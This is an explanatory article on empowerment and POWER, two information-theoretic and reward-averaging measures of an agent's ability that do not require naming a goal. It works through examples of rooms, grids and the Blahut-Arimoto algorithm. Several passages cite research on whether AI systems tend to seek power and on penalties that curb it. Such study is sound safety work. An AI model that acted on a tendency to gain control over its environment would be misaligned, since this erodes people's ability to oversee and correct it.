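# Measuring an agent's reach without naming its goal: empowerment and average attainable utility

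## The problem of measuring ability without naming a goal

Empowerment and average attainable utility are two measures of an agent's reach, the everyday idea of how much it could bring about, whatever it wanted. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Most ways of grading an agent record how well it does a particular task, but these two measures don't specify a task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general replacement for the goals that engineers write by hand for each artificial creature. Average attainable utility comes from work on AI risk. Turner, Smith and colleagues used a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) to study whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gain control over their environment.

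People often judge reach without naming a goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open and without comparing how their lives would go with and without one. They would answer just as quickly if asked whether it is better to be rich or poor, or free or in prison. Salge and colleagues call the common element preparedness, meaning that it is better to have options, other things being equal. Klyubin and colleagues saw the same element in quantities that look unrelated. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move and reproduce, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives its owner more things to do. Similarly, players of the board game Othello began to count "mobility", the number of moves open to them, and found that positions with more moves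 were better on average.

One reason to measure reach is that the goal is often unknown. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for the manager it serves. The manager's colleagues lose flexibility, but the assistant does not know what they wanted the rooms for, and they probably wanted different things. Turner and colleagues describe the same problem for developers, who may know the environment in which a system will run without knowing exactly what it will try to achieve there, or may want to reason about systems that nobody has built yet.

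In an "assistance game", an AI system starts out uncertain about a person's utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) and learns it through interaction. This design needs a true utility function that the system can identify. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) doubt that the system can rely on one, because human goals change, observers often cannot identify them, and predictions of them remain uncertain. They propose instead to score how capable a person is of attaining each of many goals that a person might have. The AI system would still need a model of how people would act if they held each goal.

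In other cases the observer is trying to find out what the goal is. A chess player who loses a queen early may be weak, or may be letting a child win. To tell which, the observer needs some idea of what the player could have done, and a measure of ability that assumed the player wanted to win would assume part of the answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, study a related problem. They measure how far behaviour looks aimed at anything when the observer has a class of candidate utility functions instead of a single known one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, treat a person's goal as a hidden random variable and measure how much someone could learn about it by watching what happens.

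Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, point out that tests of language-model agents (AI systems that act through text, for instance by browsing the web) rely on goals that take people a lot of work to design. A test with only a few end goals can also miss an agent that is pursuing something else.

Some researchers doubt that ability makes sense without a goal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. Heitzig and Potham object to empowerment in particular because it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. The worry is fair, since a prisoner who can paint the cell wall any of a thousand shades of grey has many options but,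 on most views, very little power.

### A room with n exits

All of these measures need a description of what an agent can do and what happens next. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which describes an environment as states, actions and the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another. A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next.

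The whole comparison uses one small example. An agent stands in a room with $n$ exits. Each exit leads with certainty to a different place, where the agent then stays forever. The model therefore has $n+1$ states (the room and the $n$ places), and the agent has one real choice.

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each state. "Always take exit 3" is a policy, and so is "pick an exit by rolling a die", since a policy can assign probabilities to actions instead of specifying a single one. Song and colleagues describe a language-model agent's policy as depending on both the prompt and the underlying model. The same model can therefore behave as a different agent when it has different instructions or a different memory.

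A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. For someone who cares only about reaching place 3, it gives 1 to that place and 0 to all others, while for someone who likes warm places, it gives higher numbers to warmer ones. Legg and Hutter motivate the use of reward by analogy with animal training, where a trainer cannot explain a trick to a dog but can reward the dog for doing it. Turner and colleagues first describe an environment without rewards, which lets them then put many different reward functions into it.

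Rewards arrive over time, so a measure of ability needs a way to add them up. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to collect a reward of 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then collects 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps, the first has a total of 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps, the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much weight later rewards get.

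Discounting settles this with a single discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and little more than 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. Legg and Hutter put the effective horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 steps here.

The value of a policy, from a given state and under a given reward function, is the total discounted reward that it yields on average:

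$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward in the starting state, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness. In the room, the agent collects the reward $r_{\text{room}}$ once, whichever exit it takes. If it takes exit $i$, it then collects the reward $r_i$ of place $i$ at every later step, so the value is $r_{\text{room}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_i$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the fraction equals 19, and a place with a reward of 0.7 contributes 13.3. Attainable utility is the most value an agent could get from a given state if it pursued a given reward function. In the room, this is the value of taking the best exit.

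### Bits, coins and an unreliable caller

Empowerment uses a different set of tools, from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is how many bits one random quantity tells about another. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin next door and calls out the result. If the call is always right, it removes all of the listener's uncertainty and carries 1 bit. If it is right nine times in ten, then 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the call, so the call carries 0.53 bits. A caller who shouts "heads" or "tails" at random conveys nothing. In symbols, with $X$ for the coin and $Y$ for the call,

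$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the coin that remains, on average, once the listener has heard the call.

A caller who always announces the opposite side still conveys a full bit, because a listener who knows the habit can recover the result every time. Mutual information measures how closely the call and the result are related, whether or not the call is true. If the coin has two heads, even a perfectly reliable caller conveys zero bits, because there was nothing to find out. The amount of information therefore depends on both how reliable the link is and how much its input varies.

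For an agent, the action takes the place of the coin and the resulting state takes the place of the call. Klyubin and colleagues used information theory because counting actions ignores two facts. Different actions can have the same result, as when two doors open onto one corridor, and the same action can have different results on different occasions. Mutual information accounts for both.

### Three ways to score the room

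One way to measure how much an agent can do from a given state is to count the futures it can choose between. Empowerment does this in bits. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and later states, maximized over the probabilities of the actions (the "channel capacity" from actions to states). The calculation doesn't depend on whether those states are pleasant or useful.

Unlike empowerment, average attainable utility uses rewards, but it uses many sets of them. To calculate it, one assigns a reward to each state, finds the value of the best option available to the agent, repeats this with new rewards, and averages the results. Turner and colleagues call their rescaled version POWER. They connect it to the view, held by some philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

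Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence instead scores a particular agent by the average reward it actually collects across a great many environments, of which the room could be one. Each environment has its own rewards, so the goals vary with the environment. Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

### What the room allows and what the agent makes of it

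Empowerment and average attainable utility, in their standard forms, describe a situation, such as being in a particular room with particular exits and a particular body, whereas universal intelligence describes an agent. People often confuse the two, partly because "ability" and "power" can refer to either.

A room with eight exits offers the same eight futures to a visitor who has a map and chooses the exit that suits the day's purpose, one who always takes exit 3 out of habit, and one who has noticed only two of the doors. A measure of the room alone gives all three the same score. Klyubin's group meant empowerment to work this way. In a later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv compare the calculation to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly explain that the action probabilities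 that yield the maximum are used to score the state, not to predict what anyone will do.

Measuring an agent's power by what it could achieve if it acted optimally can give odd results. Turner and colleagues note that there is a policy under which the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. To show how much the assumption of optimal action matters, they build a small environment where an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a junction where half of the actions reach one place and half reach another. Going right leads to a junction with an astronomical number of actions, where one action reaches a second place, one reaches a third, and all the others reach the first. Right is better for an agent that always acts optimally, because it can choose from three places instead of two. An agent that learns by trial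 and error would almost certainly never find the two special actions, so left offers it more.

Their remedy is to replace the best possible policy with the best policy the agent knows about for each goal, and to average over goals as before. The score then rises as the agent learns, even though the environment stays the same. Salge and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate of it, which a poor model of the world can distort.

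Information theory also has a measure that depends on the agent. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour achieves, whereas empowerment is the most it could achieve. The visitor who always takes exit 3 has no effective empowerment, even though every door works, because choices that never vary carry no information, like tosses of the coin with two heads. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of which has a key, and they credit that agent with more of it even if it chooses not to leave. Their example fits empowerment instead, because their own definition of effective empowerment uses the agents' actual policies, so a key that its owner never uses adds nothing.

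The mixture also makes it hard to tell whether a low score comes from the agent's behaviour or its surroundings. Song and colleagues, who use effective empowerment to compare language-model agents, give an example of each. One agent scores low because it keeps moving in a loop, although it could reach other states. Another scores low because boxes confine it to two squares of a grid.

An agent with the right skills may not use them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with what it would have achieved by fully using its capabilities, on a scale where 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random action. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. The scale requires a task with a known measure of success, so it cannot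 be used when the goal is unknown.

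## Empowerment: counting the futures an agent can choose between

A designer who wants an artificial creature to behave sensibly usually writes a utility function for it, or a fitness function if the creature will evolve. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) that such functions have to be designed and tweaked case by case. Whenever the task or the body changes, someone has to express both in a new function. Homeostasis partly solves this problem for living things. It keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within limits, which gives the organism a signal about which way to move. The mechanism is general, but the set of quantities it regulates had to evolve separately in each group of organisms.

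Klyubin and colleagues wanted a local utility function, which an agent could use without knowing the whole world or having a very long history of experience. They also wanted it to be universal, so that one function would serve every species while its values adapted to each body and habitat. They hoped it would help individuals survive and speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape, since selection alone gives an organism very little feedback during its life.

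Empowerment builds on the psychologist James Gibson's argument that animals see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same sensation has no control over its world, while one that can reliably bring about either of two states, and can tell them apart, has two futures to choose from. For an agent with nothing particular to do, the advice was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Whether keeping options open is good preparation for later tasks is a separate question from how to count them.

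### From action sequences to sensor readings

Suppose that an agent in state $s$ chooses a sequence of $k$ actions, carries it out, and then reads its sensor. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the sequence to the reading:

$$\mathfrak{E}_k(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_k)} I(A_1,\dots,A_k\,;\,S_k \mid s)$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_k$ are the actions, $S_k$ is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the possible action sequences. Researchers call this $n$-step empowerment, but here $k$ is the number of steps because $n$ is already the number of exits from the room. If the sensor shows the whole state, $S_k$ is the state the agent ends up in.

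The environment fixes the probability of each reading given each sequence, and only the probabilities of the sequences can vary. Sequences that lead to the same readings with the same probabilities count as a single option. If an agent's many sequences produce only two different outcomes, Klyubin and colleagues say it has two "meta-actions".

The channel has to describe what actions cause. If someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast predicts rain, a record of their behavior will show high mutual information between umbrellas and rain, even though umbrellas do not cause rain. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot by itself distinguish an action that causes an outcome from one that is only correlated with it. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention. One sets the action from outside, regardless of what the agent would have done, and observes what follows.

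When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless square grid, where it could step in four directions or stay put. In $k$ steps it can reach $2k^2+2k+1$ squares, which gives $\log_2 5$ bits for one step, $\log_2 13$ for two and $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits, for five. When they added a box that cannot move, it blocked the agent's path and lowered five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 squares. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment next to it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because outcomes can now also differ in the box's final position. The formula is the same in both cases and contains nothing specific to boxes or obstacles.

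The formula also covers death without a special rule. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. A predator in a maze would then lower the empowerment of the squares near it, even though distances in the maze stay the same.

### The room, with and without misfires

In the room with $n$ exits, each exit leads with certainty to one place, so the mutual information between exit and place equals the uncertainty about the place. This is largest, at $\log_2 n$ bits, when all $n$ places are equally likely. Eight exits give 3 bits, and doubling the number of exits adds one bit. The agent can never leave the place it reaches, so its empowerment there is zero.

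Suppose a room has two exits, and each action sends the agent through the wrong exit 10% of the time. The two actions are symmetric, so the best probabilities are 50% each. The agent's destination then has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.47 bits remain once we know which action it took. Empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, the same as for the unreliable caller. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states that an agent can bring about. In this room, that number is $2^{0.53}$, or about 1.44.

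Empowerment depends on how an action fails. If a misfire left the agent in the room, empowerment would be 0.9 bits, because the agent would never end up in the wrong place and an observer could always recognize a failure.

Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a larger noisy example, a taxi with a 20% chance of moving at random on a five-by-five grid. The state includes the passenger's position and destination, so there are 500 states. Empowerment ranges from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (units based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits each), equivalent to roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. It is higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It is also higher near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up changes the world in a way that isn't possible elsewhere.

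### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When the noise is less symmetric, the best probabilities are not obvious. The standard way to find them is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It treats each whole sequence as a single action $a$ and requires the probability $p(s' \mid a)$ of each outcome $s'$.

1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting values also work, but Salge and colleagues warn that none may be zero, because the later steps only multiply probabilities and can never revive an action that starts at zero.
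2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: $p(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s' \mid a)$.
3. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes differ from that overall pattern: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\ln \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$.
4. Multiply each action's probability by $e^{d(a)}$, then divide all of them by their total so that they again add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new probabilities. The average of $d(a)$, weighted by the current probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment, and the calculation stops when that estimate barely changes.

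In a room with two exits, one action always leads through the left exit, and the other leads through either exit with equal probability. If the agent chooses each action half the time, it ends up on the left 75% of the time. The reliable action then has $d = 0.288$ and the unreliable one has $d = 0.144$. Multiplying each action's probability by its $e^{d}$ and rescaling moves the probabilities from 50/50 to about 54/46. A second round gives 56/44, and they eventually settle at 60/40. The estimate rises from 0.311 bits to 0.317 and finally 0.322. At 60/40 both actions have the same $d$, so shifting probability from one to the other can't raise the estimate further.

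The gain in this example is tiny, but the amount of computation can be very large. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten steps. In the version by Jung and colleagues, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

In a continuous world where positions have unlimited precision and nothing is random, any two pushes of slightly different strength lead to different states, so every action counts as a separate option. Jung and colleagues prevent this by adding a little random noise, which they interpret as the limited resolution of real sensors and motors. They also let the agent learn the transition probabilities from experience instead of assuming it already knows them.

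Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing all the sequences. They train a neural network to look at where an agent started and where it ended up, and to guess which actions it took in between. If $q$ is the probability that the network assigns to the actions actually taken, then

$$I(A;S' \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(A \mid S', s)\right]$$

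In the room with $n$ exits and equal probabilities, a network that always identifies the exit has $\log q = 0$, so the right-hand side is the full $\log_2 n$ bits. A network that guesses at random has $q = 1/n$, so the right-hand side is zero. Errors in the network can therefore only lower the estimate of the agent's empowerment. The method alternates between improving the network and adjusting the action probabilities. It learns from recorded experience, which allowed Mohamed and Rezende to work directly from images.

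For robots and other physical systems, a common shortcut is to treat the dynamics as approximately linear around the path the system would follow without control, which makes the capacity much easier to calculate. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that this approximation is reasonable only for small enough control signals and doesn't determine which action the agent should take. It proposes calculating empowerment around a planned sequence of controls instead, and improving the plan so that it leads towards states with more empowerment.

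### A hundred actions, one of which is different

Empowerment uses the action probabilities that maximize mutual information, because giving every action equal probability can understate the agent's choices. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has 100 actions. At first all of them have the same effect, and the mutual information is zero under either method. The agent then moves to a state where 99 actions still lead to one place but the last leads somewhere else. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, since the agent ends up in the first place 99% of the time. Empowerment is about 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the value for a choice between two futures.

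The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this answer in one round. The odd action leads to a place with a probability of 1%, so step 4 multiplies the action's probability by 100. It multiplies the probability of each other action by only about 1.01. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half, and the other 99 share the rest.

Longer sequences make the problem worse. In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has two actions with different outcomes, but one of the three states is a dead end it can never leave. Over one step, equal probabilities correctly give two effective options. Over five steps there are 32 sequences, most of which finish in the dead end, and equal probabilities give only 1.14 effective options. The best probabilities give two at every horizon, because they put almost no weight on duplicate routes to the dead end.

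Taking the maximum also has a drawback. If one action leads to one outcome and all the others lead to another, empowerment is one bit whether the agent has 100 actions or a trillion. Empowerment therefore shares the difficulty that Turner and colleagues raised about assuming optimal action in their own measure.

### Effective empowerment

The term "effective empowerment" comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), where it measures the influence of a person who works with an AI assistant. The measure uses the person's actual behaviour, partly because a system that watches someone work can collect examples of what they do, but not of what they would do under a better policy.

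The calculation looks at one action at a time. It takes the agent's current action $a_t$ and a future state $s_+$, and measures

$$I(a_t\,;\,s_+ \mid s_t)$$

where both the action and everything that happens afterwards follow the agent's real behaviour. The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer states more likely than distant ones. A discount factor of 0.95 puts it about 20 steps ahead on average. The 2024 paper adds up these amounts over time, with later ones discounted, so that an assistant has a reason to put the person in a good position for later. Song and colleagues take the average over the states that a language-model agent visits.

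In a room with two reliable exits, a visitor who takes the left exit nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits, out of a possible 1 bit, if we consider only the next state. A visitor who has no preference and tosses a coin gets the full bit, so a person with a settled preference can score lower than one who chooses at random.

Looking at single actions also changes what counts as noise. On an open grid, the first move has some effect on where the agent is after 20 steps, but the next 19 moves blur it. If we measure only the first action's effect, those later moves count as noise, even though the agent chose them. Empowerment over $k$ steps treats them as part of the action sequence.

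*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses effective empowerment to decide what an AI assistant should write on a person's behalf. The mutual information between the person's next piece of text and the future cannot exceed the entropy of that text, so writing text that another language model can easily predict gives the person little influence over what happens next. The assistant learns to write this text and leave the less predictable parts to the person. Unpredictable text may still have little influence, because entropy only sets an upper limit.

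### Scripts and policies that react

In the original definition, an agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance and follows it regardless of what happens, which engineers call open-loop control. A closed-loop agent observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Mohamed and Rezende point out that open-loop sequences are used only to calculate empowerment, and that an agent seeking empowerment can still react to events when it acts.

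Even so, leaving reactions out of the calculation can make an agent look powerless when it isn't. For example, a lift might take a visitor to one of two floors at random. Each floor has two buttons that open doors to the same two places, but the wiring on the upper floor is reversed. If the visitor decides in advance which button to press, either choice leads to each place with equal probability, so open-loop empowerment is zero. A visitor who checks the floor number before pressing can choose the place every time, and so has one bit of empowerment.

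Ordinary mutual information is a poor tool for agents that react, because information then flows in both directions. Suppose that an agent wears a raincoat whenever it rained the day before. Its clothes carry information about the weather, but only because the weather affected the clothes. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, a doctoral thesis from the same research group at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a version of empowerment that allows feedback and measures it with directed information. The communication theorist James Massey had introduced this quantity in 1990:

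$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t\,;\,S_t \mid S_1,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

At each step, one measures how much the actions so far reveal about the new observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed. For the agent with the raincoat, the actions reveal nothing more on any day, provided that each day's weather is independent of the last. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a known law that the total mutual information between actions and observations equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to actions. The paper defines an agent's plasticity as the most that observations could influence its actions. It also extends directed information to any stretch of time, so that one could measure how much an agent's actions today can affect what it observes next week.

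Salge and colleagues expected feedback to add a lot of computation but make little difference in most settings. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, found settings where it makes a large difference. In one, a robot stands beside a narrow bridge over water, with a wide open area on the other side. Wind sometimes blows the robot onto a neighbouring square, and falling into the water is fatal. Many scripts that would cross the bridge in calm weather end in the water. Open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge, so a robot that always moves towards higher values stays where it is. When the calculation allows the robot to correct its course, the values rise steadily across the bridge.

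They saw a similar pattern when they used empowerment to correct a simple controller that steers an agent down a hallway and into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, both versions guided the agent around the obstacle. When noise disturbed a fifth of the moves, only the version with feedback still did. Tiomkin and colleagues think that earlier studies missed the difference because noise weakened control gradually in their environments and a single mistake was rarely final.

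Their measure, process empowerment, is the amount of information that the whole history of actions and intermediate observations gives about the final observation. Unlike directed information, it can include information that has nothing to do with the agent. If a coin lands at the first step and stays on the table until the last, the history contains the coin's final state, so process empowerment is one bit even for an agent that cannot touch the coin, while directed information is zero. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes such noise, but they kept it because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can be extended to it and they had no equally convenient method for a version without the noise.

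### Oscillating values and missing paths

Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment in an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They object that the number of steps has to be chosen arbitrarily, without accounting for how much an agent discounts the future. They also give an environment where the result depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it does not converge as that number grows.

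For example, an agent may start in a hall with two side rooms. At each step it must move, either from the hall into one of the rooms or from a room back to the hall. After one step it could be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it must be back in the hall, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment keeps alternating between 1 and 0 bits as the horizon grows, although nobody would say that the agent's power changes with the horizon.

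Their other objection is that empowerment measures only where the agent ends up. Suppose two travellers will each have lunch in one of two towns and dinner in one of two others. For the first traveller, each lunch town leads to a different dinner town, so choosing lunch also settles dinner. The second can go from either lunch town to either dinner town. Both have 1 bit of empowerment over where they eat lunch and 1 bit over where they eat dinner. Yet the second can choose the best lunch and the best dinner independently, while the first may have to give up one to get the other. Turner and colleagues construct a pair of environments where empowerment is equal at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over its path.

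Effective empowerment draws the future state at a random distance, which removes the oscillation because the average includes both even and odd steps. It replaces the number of steps with a discount factor, which also addresses the complaint about discounting. But a single future state still gives little information about the path.

A fuller reply is to measure the agent's influence over the entire sequence of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to trajectory that any policy can achieve, including policies that react to everything seen so far. This value is never lower than the original one over the same number of steps, because the allowed policies include scripts and the trajectory includes the final state. If nothing is random, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. The first traveller has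 two journeys and so 1 bit, while the second has four journeys and 2 bits. In the hall with two side rooms, the values for one to four steps are 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits, so they no longer go up and down.

Process empowerment accounts for the agent's reactions but solves neither of these puzzles. It still measures only information about the final observation, and Tiomkin and colleagues show that it equals open-loop empowerment whenever the environment is deterministic. Both travellers would get 1 bit, and the hall's value would still alternate between 1 and 0.

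Counting trajectories still requires choosing a horizon, since the total in the hall keeps growing as the period gets longer. Dividing by the number of steps gives a rate that approaches half a bit per step in this case, but it gives the distant future as much weight as the next moment. Turner and colleagues suggested that a capacity defined over trajectories might deal with their examples. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes, because it builds on the value an agent could obtain by acting optimally.

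## Average attainable utility: how well an agent could do over many goals

Empowerment gives the same weight to every future an agent can pick out, however useful that future is. Average attainable utility reflects how well the agent could do with those futures, which matches Turner and colleagues' view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. That view fits ordinary judgements quite well. Money counts as power because it helps with many goals, and someone who is tied up has little power because most goals are out of reach. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Turner offered some evidence from French, where *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power".

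That evidence links power to ability, but doesn't give us a way to express ability as a number. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from the more cautious idea that an agent is in a more powerful position if it can bring about a larger set of "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one room has exits to places A and B, and another has exits to A, B and C, the second room offers more. But if the second room's exits lead to C, D and E instead, neither set contains the other, so inclusion doesn't rank the rooms. The paper examines four ways of comparing positions and finds that each leaves many pairs unranked. Averaging over goals gives every position a number, so any two can be ranked, but someone has to decide which goals to include.

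### Protecting goals that nobody has specified

The idea grew out of a practical problem. Suppose that designers tell a factory robot to fetch something and forget to mention the expensive equipment in its way. The robot may break the equipment, and correcting its goal afterwards won't repair the damage. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, describes a method called attainable utility preservation. The robot receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing what it could attain under other, "auxiliary" reward functions:

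$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most value the robot could get under auxiliary reward function $i$ if it first took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing.

Turner tested the method in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, which contained no information about what the designers wanted. Five random reward functions were enough to make the agent take a longer path to its destination when the shorter one would have pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. In the AXRP interview, Turner explained this informally by saying that abilities tend to go together. For instance, an agent that dies can no longer do much of anything. Turner had no formal explanation at the time and began the work that led to POWER to find one.

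### Two corrections to a simple average

Turner and colleagues call attainable utility "optimal value" and write it $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, for a reward function $R$, a state $s$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution of reward functions, then average attainable utility is

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

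The agent chooses its best policy separately for each reward function, and we then average the results. For example, a room might have two exits, where the places behind them have rewards of 0.2 and 0.7 under one reward function, 0.9 and 0.4 under a second, and 0.3 and 0.1 under a third. An agent that picks the better exit each time gets 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.63 on average. If we averaged the rewards first, the two places would be worth 0.47 and 0.40, and the agent would seem to get at most 0.47. The agent gains the difference by choosing the exit that suits each goal.

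One of the two faults Turner and colleagues find with this average as a measure of power is that it includes the reward for being in the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which criticizes arguments that AI systems will seek power, similarly describes their notion of power as concerning valuable states that agents can achieve in the future.

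The other fault is that the average grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even if the agent has no choices. In a state that the agent can never leave, with an average reward of 0.5 per step, average attainable utility is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 50 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

POWER corrects both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

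Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the present reward. The remaining rewards have weights of $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$, $\gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, starting from the next step, for an agent that acts optimally under each reward function.

In the room with $n$ exits, the attainable utility is $r_{\text{room}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{best}}$, where $r_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best place. The two corrections leave only $r_{\text{best}}$. If the best place has a reward of 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, it contributes 13.3 before the corrections and 0.7 after them. The corrected value would be 0.7 for any other discount factor too.

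The first correction does not remove all the rewards that the agent cannot control. An agent locked in a cell cannot control its future rewards there, but they still count, so the cell's POWER equals the cell's average reward. Klyubin and colleagues gave a dead agent an empowerment of zero, but POWER has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward would add 10 to the POWER of every state, so only the differences between states are meaningful.

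### What another exit is worth

To calculate POWER for the room, we need to choose a distribution of rewards, and the results depend on which one we choose. Turner and colleagues often draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which treats all the states alike.

The probability that one place has a reward below some number $x$ is then just $x$, and the probability that all $n$ of them do is $x^n$. The best reward is above $x$ the rest of the time, so its average is

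$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Average attainable utility is 1/2 with one exit, 2/3 with two, and 8/9 with eight. Going from one exit to two adds 0.17, while going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.05. Empowerment goes up by one bit in both cases.

POWER levels off here partly because no reward can be higher than 1. If rewards instead follow a normal distribution, one more place always has a chance of being much better than all the others. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for rewards within fixed limits, but the average of the best reward still exists for a normal distribution. The table gives this average for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

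| Exits | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, uniform rewards | Average best reward, normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.889 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.941 | 1.77 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 | 3.25 |

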